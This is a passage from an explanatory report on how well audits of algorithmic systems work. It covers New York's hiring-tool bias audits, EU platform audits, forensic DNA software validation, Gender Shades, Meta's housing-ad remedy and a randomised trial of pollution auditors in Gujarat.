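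Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used "test data", which the city allows when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data in the remaining 9%.

Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function instead of the employer's tool. With enough applicants, about half of every group will then score above the median, and every impact ratio will be close to 1, however biased the tool is. In other audits, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

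An audit based on real applicants may include few or no applicants from the employer that publishes it. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. The law allows employers to share data like this, but an applicant to one of these companies cannot tell how the tool treated that company's applicants.

Many audits also failed to follow simple instructions. A correctly calculated impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could count as the highest. The law also requires the date when the employer started using the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

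One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which this auditor had failed a tool. The law sets no pass mark, so "passed" can only mean that a tool met criteria the auditor chose.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

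Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The two counts suggest that the city's checks were weak, but they do not provide a violation rate. The 17 problems are only potential violations, and one company may account for several. Both reviews also covered only companies that researchers had already listed as publishing an audit, so they could not detect what is probably the more serious violation, failing to publish a required audit at all.

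The city had relied mainly on complaints to find them. In June 2025 the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that it had not received many. She added that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The low number of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Even if the hotline worked perfectly, applicants would have no reason to call if an employer had not disclosed its tool.

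The department's lack of expertise is a better excuse, but only a partial one, because the city's technology office had agreed to help it assess tools and audits and the department rarely asked. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considered such investigations permissible but rare.

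The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Better complaint handling will do little about employers that applicants don't know to complain about.

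The city's leadership changed in 2026. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech reported by The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* in October, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

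This could make the law much more effective, but in August the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement as quiet. It also warned employers not to take that as a sign of low risk.

### Other states have chosen different rules

Connecticut modelled parts of its new hiring law on New York's but left out the audit. From October 2027, employers must tell people that they use an automated tool and disclose its name, its purpose and the personal data it analyses. Courts may consider an employer's bias tests when deciding a discrimination claim, so employers still have some reason to run them. Earlier versions of the bill would have made employers state the main reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators removed that requirement.

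Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Employers must also disclose their use of AI, but as of June the state had postponed its detailed rules on disclosure, according to Washington Legal Foundation.

New York requires employers to measure and publish a tool's impact ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 could comply by publishing that figure. The same employer might be breaking the law in Illinois, which prohibits the discrimination itself. But Illinois would not require it to calculate the ratio, and its applicants might never learn of the disparity.

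### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to have an outside auditor check each year whether they meet the Act's duties, which range from explaining how they recommend posts to assessing risks to elections and children. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform then has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. The European Commission receives the reports and can open a case, so a bad result has more immediate consequences than in New York.

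The first round of audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that accounting firms use to check things other than historical accounts. It lets auditors collect evidence by inspecting documents or samples of code, watching staff carry out a procedure, questioning managers, asking third parties for confirmation, or repeating a procedure independently.

Audits designed for stable systems suit a company's internal controls. If two managers have to approve every payment, an auditor who confirms this in June can reasonably expect it to be true in July, unless somebody changes the rule. A recommender system keeps learning from new data, so it may behave differently in July even if nobody has changed a rule. Solarova and colleagues argue that such audits therefore struggle with platforms.

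EU rules require audit evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no numerical threshold, which leaves auditors a lot of room for judgement. To see how auditors used this freedom, Solarova and colleagues compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three, and KPMG audited TikTok.

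| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends posts | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, and found that they had an effect | EY checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | KPMG could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period |
| Protect minors, including from adverts based on profiling | EY said it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure | EY accepted the age that users had stated | KPMG gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission had an open case |
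| Do not target adverts using sensitive data, such as health | EY found that advertisers could choose only from a list of permitted options | EY noted that contracts made the party controlling the data responsible for it | KPMG tested a filter that blocks adverts containing forbidden keywords |

Even the better tests can leave open how large an effect is and whether adverts target people indirectly. If changing a setting replaces 3 of the first 100 recommended posts on one platform and 60 on another, an auditor could truthfully say that the setting influences recommendations on both. A list of permitted targeting options or a keyword filter can also miss an advert that reaches people with an illness through their interests, much as a hiring tool can infer gender from hobbies.

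Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not verify something. The other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. This could encourage auditors to keep quiet about what they don't know, or encourage platforms to choose auditors who keep quiet.

There are more innocent explanations. TikTok may have supplied less evidence than the others, or KPMG may have applied the standard more strictly. EY may have described its methods in confidential parts of the reports, which the researchers could not see. Facebook and Instagram belong to the same company and may share systems, which could partly explain why their reports are nearly identical. The study therefore shows that readers cannot compare the published conclusions, but it does not show which auditor did the better job.

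The researchers recommend adding tests with simulated users. For example, auditors could create accounts that pose as teenagers and adults with the same interests, then compare the adverts each account sees. This would measure what the platform does, although these results could also go out of date quickly. The study covers only the first yearly audits, so later reports may use better methods.

### DNA software that could meet a standard despite weak tests

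A more detailed standard might seem to be the solution, but experience with forensic software suggests that the wording matters a great deal. When a crime scene sample contains DNA from several people, laboratories often use a statistical program to judge whether a suspect was one of them. The program calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed / probability of the results if the suspect did not

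A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are a thousand times as probable if the suspect contributed as if they did not, which is different from thousand-to-one odds of guilt. By March 2025, STRmix, a leading program of this kind, was in use in 91 US laboratories and had been used in over 690,000 cases worldwide, according to its makers.

A laboratory has to test such a program before using it in criminal cases, and since 2020 the US standard ASB 018 has described how. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five laboratory audits of STRmix from 2016 to 2024 with the standard's formal requirements and stated aims.

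The study found that all five audits could count as compliant if every unclear requirement was read as loosely as possible. An official assessor might have been stricter. Three of the audits were older than the standard, and only one, by the Maryland State Police, claimed to follow it. The study is therefore about what the standard would permit, and does not show that the laboratories exploited it.

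The audits had several weaknesses:

- **Human input.** An analyst has to tell the program how many people contributed to a sample. In one New York City audit, analysts underestimated this number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland gave the program the correct number instead, which they would not know in a real case.
- **Pass marks.** The audits said that results should be "high" or "close" without giving figures. In Maryland's tests, the program wrongly linked up to 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample, or about 13 in every 1,000, and missed up to 16% of the real contributors. The laboratory said that the program had performed as expected.
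- **Small or easy samples.** Maryland used a single four-person sample to test whether repeated runs give similar results, while a New York City audit used eight samples. All five laboratories tested accuracy only on DNA from one person, although the standard also considers simple two-person mixtures suitable.
- **Limits on use.** None of the laboratories used the errors it found to rule out particular types of sample. One New York City report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Another said that trained analysts would recognise certain errors and correct them, but did not test whether they could.

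In at least two federal cases, judges excluded the program's results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had tested successfully. If a laboratory sets no such range, the defence has weaker grounds to challenge the results. In another case, a judge counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence, so a loosely worded standard can make a weak audit look more convincing.

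Jin and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the wording of ASB 018. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors and perform "sufficient" studies, without saying what would be enough. It also has separate requirements for measuring accuracy and for evaluating the analyst's input, so a laboratory can meet both without measuring how much the analyst's mistakes reduce accuracy.

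Five reports are a small sample, given that there should be around a hundred for STRmix in the US, but they were the only ones in the public repository. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, so they know it unusually well but also have an established position in the debate. Readers can still check their main point by reading the standard.

They recommend that standards specify who must do what, including the intermediate steps. For instance, a laboratory should first write down which samples it intends to analyse and what error rate it will accept, so that its tests can show where the program fails. This also matters for the European standards for the AI Act, because providers who follow them are presumed to comply with the Act. If the standard on data tells the provider of a hiring tool only to "consider" whether its old CVs are representative,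 the provider might meet that requirement just by writing that it did so.

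## Whether audits and disclosure change what companies do

The reviews of audits in New York, the EU and US crime laboratories assess how well auditors did their work, not whether auditing a hiring tool makes it fairer. To find that out, researchers have to compare audited tools with similar unaudited ones.

### What would show an effect

Suppose a regulator orders audits of some providers, and the average gap between groups' selection rates in their tools falls from 12 percentage points to 6 within a year. The audits may have caused this, but perhaps every provider switched to a better language model that year. If the gap among similar unaudited providers fell from 12 points to 8, the best estimate of the audits' effect is

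(6 − 12) − (8 − 12) = −2 percentage points

The other 4 points would probably have disappeared anyway. Researchers often have less to work with than this:

| Comparison | Measurements needed | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Audited companies before and after | Two, of audited companies only | The companies might have improved without an audit |
| Audited and unaudited companies afterwards | One, of both groups | The groups may have differed from the start |
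| Changes in both groups | Two, of both groups | Auditors may have picked companies that were about to change |
| Changes in both groups, after a lottery decided who got an audit | Two, of both groups | Chance, if there are few companies; unaudited companies may also react |

None of the studies described so far of New York's hiring audits or the EU's platform audits, including those from 2025 and 2026, uses even the weakest of these comparisons to find out whether the systems became fairer. Stanford's transparency index follows AI developers over time, but it measures what they publish, not how their models affect people.

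### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence that a public audit can change products is several years old and concerns *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). The study tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (which makes Face++) that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared error rates by gender and skin colour. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

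All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named:

| Company | Errors for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 | Errors for lighter-skinned men, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
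| Megvii (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Amazon (not named) | not measured | 31.4% | not measured | 0.0% |
| Kairos (not named) | not measured | 22.5% | not measured | 0.0% |

The photographs included 271 darker-skinned women, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The timing is also consistent with the study having prompted the changes, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions.

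The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak, though, because nobody tested their programs in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% then, it would have fallen by about 19 percentage points without the company being named, about as much as Microsoft's did. The researchers chose Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first study. Kairos therefore knew about the audit and may have reacted to it, which would make the effect of being named look smaller than it was.

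The fact that darker-skinned women benefited most is also weak evidence that the audit caused the changes. The programs already made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men, so any general improvement would have shown up mainly in the other groups. The audit plausibly caused the changes, but with only five companies, there is no reliable estimate of how large its effect was.

IBM's own test also shows why someone outside the company should repeat the measurement. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found, but it had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

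### Fixing what the auditors measured

A company may respond to an audit by improving only the thing that was audited. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then researchers had publicly audited Microsoft and Amazon for gender recognition, but no one had audited Clarifai. The figures are the gaps in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst of four groups defined by gender and skin colour:

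| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Age | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Recognising the celebrity | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |

The two audited companies did far better than Clarifai on gender but had very large gaps on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may encourage companies to improve only on the tasks that auditors publicly test.

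This is quite likely, but the table can't prove it because there are no earlier figures for age, and the gaps may have been even larger before. A gap can also be small because a system performs poorly for everyone. Clarifai detected smiles correctly only 56% of the time when half the celebrities were smiling, which is little better than guessing.

The same thing could happen in hiring. New York's law makes employers publish figures on sex and race but not on age or disability, so a provider that wants good published figures has no reason to look at the other two.

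Improving the audited task may not be the most useful change either. Raji and colleagues point out that gender recognition can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the error rates are equal. Companies made bigger changes in June 2020, during protests over racism in the US. IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, at least for a time. Civil rights groups had been citing Gender Shades for two years by then, but it is hard to separate its influence from the protests'.

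### Facebook's housing adverts

Outsiders' findings about Facebook's housing adverts eventually had the backing of a court. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought adverts with the same budget and the same neutral targeting, and found that Facebook still showed them to very different people. Their adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was about 90% male, while those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was about 85% female. The delivery of housing adverts was also skewed by race.

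The company, now called Meta, settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance that year and changed how advertisers could choose their audiences. Sapiezynski and colleagues then tested the replacement tool and found that it was still biased, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

The US government sued Meta in June 2022 and settled within a week. The Justice Department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, gives the terms. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum but trivial for the company. More importantly, it stopped using the biased tool for housing adverts and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" to make the people who see a housing advert more like the people who could have seen it.

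The system compares two shares for each group *g*. The eligible share *e* is the group's share of all the adverts that the advertiser's potential audience saw in the past 30 days. The delivered share *d* is its share of the views of this particular advert. Then

variance = ½ × Σ |*e*₍g₎ − *d*₍g₎|

Suppose the audience eligible to see an advert is 15% Black, 20% Hispanic, 60% White and 5% other, but these groups receive 8%, 15%, 73% and 4% of the views. The differences are 7, 5, 13 and 1 points, and the variance is half their sum, 13%. This is roughly the share of views that Meta would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience. The system is meant to do this by changing the bids that Meta places for the advertiser in the automatic auctions that decide who sees which advert. Meta doesn't record its users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

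The settlement does not require a low variance for every advert, but sets a target for the share of adverts below each limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024. For adverts with more than 1,000 views, they were:

| Limit on variance | Target share of adverts | Meta's result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
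| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the four targets that included smaller adverts. Guidehouse, the consultancy that checks compliance, recalculated all eight results and got the same figures as Meta. But it started from totals that Meta had supplied, so the match mainly confirms Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on invented data and judged its choices reasonable. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, though the Justice Department had to agree to the choice. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse cannot look inside Meta's systems and runs no test adverts.

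These reports also have no figures from before the system existed, so they cannot show what it changed.

### Testing the remedy with and without the system

Imana and colleagues made the missing comparison by running 36 pairs of identical adverts, half to measure differences by race and half by gender. In each pair they labelled one advert as housing, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabelled. The adverts were actually for things like hair products, golf and university courses, because advertisers aren't allowed to leave real housing adverts unlabelled.

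The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system, but with it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance for gender was below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests even without the system, so there was less to correct.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the adverts' average delivery with the system on. Those adverts were therefore bound to look fairly close to the target. The experiment still shows that the system pulled very different adverts towards a similar audience.

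Adverts with Meta's system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six tests of the hair product advert, the disparity shrank but both of the groups compared saw less of the advert. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertiser's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so the reduced reach and higher cost seem avoidable.

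The targets count views instead of people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also give every advert the same weight. Meta is allowed to leave 19% of adverts with more than 1,000 views above the 10% limit for race. In a sample of US political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could meet the target while leaving most views uncorrected. There is no evidence that it does this, but the researchers spent only $20 on each advert, so they didn't test how the system treats large campaigns.

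Meta has voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, where the settlement sets no targets. The researchers ran the hair product advert under each label, and measured the share of views that went to Black users:

| Label on the advert | Share of views by Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Jobs or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% |
| Housing (required by the settlement) | 43–44% |

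The estimated eligible share was 42%. On those figures, the required version removed nearly all of the disparity, while the voluntary version removed perhaps a quarter. This is unusually direct evidence that legal targets matter, because the company, the advert and supposedly the system were the same. But the researchers tested only one advert, running it three times under each label, so the test would be worth repeating with other adverts.

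The experiments measure the effect of the remedy, not of the earlier audits. Those audits probably helped to bring about the lawsuit, but no one can say whether the government would have sued without them. When the parties agreed the targets in January 2023, the Justice Department said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Its case page, last updated in January 2025, lists reviewer's reports only up to December 2024. The page therefore does not show whether Meta met the targets for the last 22 months of that period, or has kept to them since.

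### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

In the 2013 paper *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a randomized trial of whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. The trial covered environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, not audits of AI systems. Polluting plants there had to be audited every year, and each plant hired its own auditor.

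They divided 473 plants into two groups at random. Plants in the comparison group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the others, the researchers changed the rules:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

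Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which made the plants appear compliant.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked in both groups were more truthful under the new rules, so a lack of skill could not have been the main problem.

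The plants then polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, on average, than the other group. If pollution follows a bell curve, this would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The worst polluters accounted for much of the reduction, presumably because they had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

Because plants got the new rules by lottery, the trial is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Gender Shades follow-up. But the researchers changed several things together, so the trial cannot separate the effects of randomly assigning auditors, changing their fees and repeating their measurements.

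### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Companies often choose and pay their own AI auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Employers in New York do this for audits of their hiring tools, and platforms do it for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. The EU rules forbid fees that depend on the result and bar an auditor from serving the same platform for more than ten years in a row, but an auditor who wants to be rehired within that limit still has a reason to be lenient.

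Suppose an auditor earns $10,000 a year from an employer and would lose four more years of business by reporting a bad result. Honesty would then cost the auditor $40,000. If a false report would cost the auditor $500,000 in lost reputation if discovered, but the chance of discovery is only 1%, the expected cost of lying is $5,000. When a regulator assigns the auditors, the employer can't take its business elsewhere, so honesty costs nothing. If the regulator also rechecks one audit in five and catches every false report it rechecks, the expected cost of lying rises to $100,000.

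Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compare audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and argue that AI policy has neglected how such systems are designed. They look at how auditors are selected and paid, how an authority decides whom to audit, what access and legal protection auditors get, which professional standards apply, and what has to happen after an audit. They also think the pool of permitted auditors is often too narrow, and want more room for journalists, community groups and others who have no contract with the audited company.

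Some features of the Gujarat trial would be difficult to copy. An engineer can put a second probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a fixed legal limit, but two honest auditors of a hiring tool may disagree because one measures selection rates and the other measures errors. A regulator would first have to specify the measure and the data. Rechecking would then be fairly simple, and it would quickly expose, for example, the New York auditors who produced scores with a random number function.

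Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of competent auditors. There may be enough for hiring tools, but few organisations can examine the most capable AI models, and a developer may object to a particular auditor for security reasons.

The larger difference is that Gujarat's regulator could fine plants or shut them down after a bad report. New York sets no minimum impact ratio, so a truthful auditor there might produce more accurate figures without leading companies to change their tools.

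In 2018, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from a team led by Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union. The German Marshall Fund paper describes the final report, from July 2020, as scathing, which suggests the auditors were independent enough to criticise their client. But nothing obliged Facebook to act on it, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them. Murphy later wrote that the audit had produced important results that the company's next crisis overshadowed.

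A city could run its own version of the Gujarat trial by assigning auditors to a random half of employers. It would need about 290 employers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of tools with an impact ratio below 0.8. That seems possible for hiring tools in a large city. There are too few developers of the largest AI models to run such a trial on them, so evidence about them will probably always depend on weaker comparisons.

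### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

The German Marshall Fund paper warns of "audit-washing", in which a company uses a poor audit to claim credit or to excuse a harmful practice. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors passed 93 of every 100 plants. Even if they were right about all 7 plants they failed, 52 of the 93 they passed, or 56%, were really above the limit. The share among all plants was 59%, so a pass barely changed the chance that a plant was above the limit. It could still have persuaded a regulator to inspect somewhere else.

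Even a sound test can give false reassurance if a company uses it to address a concern the test doesn't measure. Raji, Xu and colleagues mention Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, citing a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. Accuracy had no bearing on the legal actions the company faced over how it had collected people's photographs.

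Defenders of early audit laws can reply that even flawed audits produce data and train people, and that lawmakers can tighten the rules later. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports this. Auditors there already knew how to measure pollution, and many started reporting it truthfully once the incentives changed. A state with no audit system would have had to train them first. Many of New York's published audits are poor, but because they were published, researchers could show what was wrong with them. The detailed targets in the Facebook settlement also let Imana and colleagues identify the gaps.

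Audits build up useful data only if they rest on real measurements and outsiders can check them. Scores from a random number function, for example, contain no information about hiring. Gujarat's scheme had been running for more than a decade before the trial, and experience alone had not made its auditors honest.
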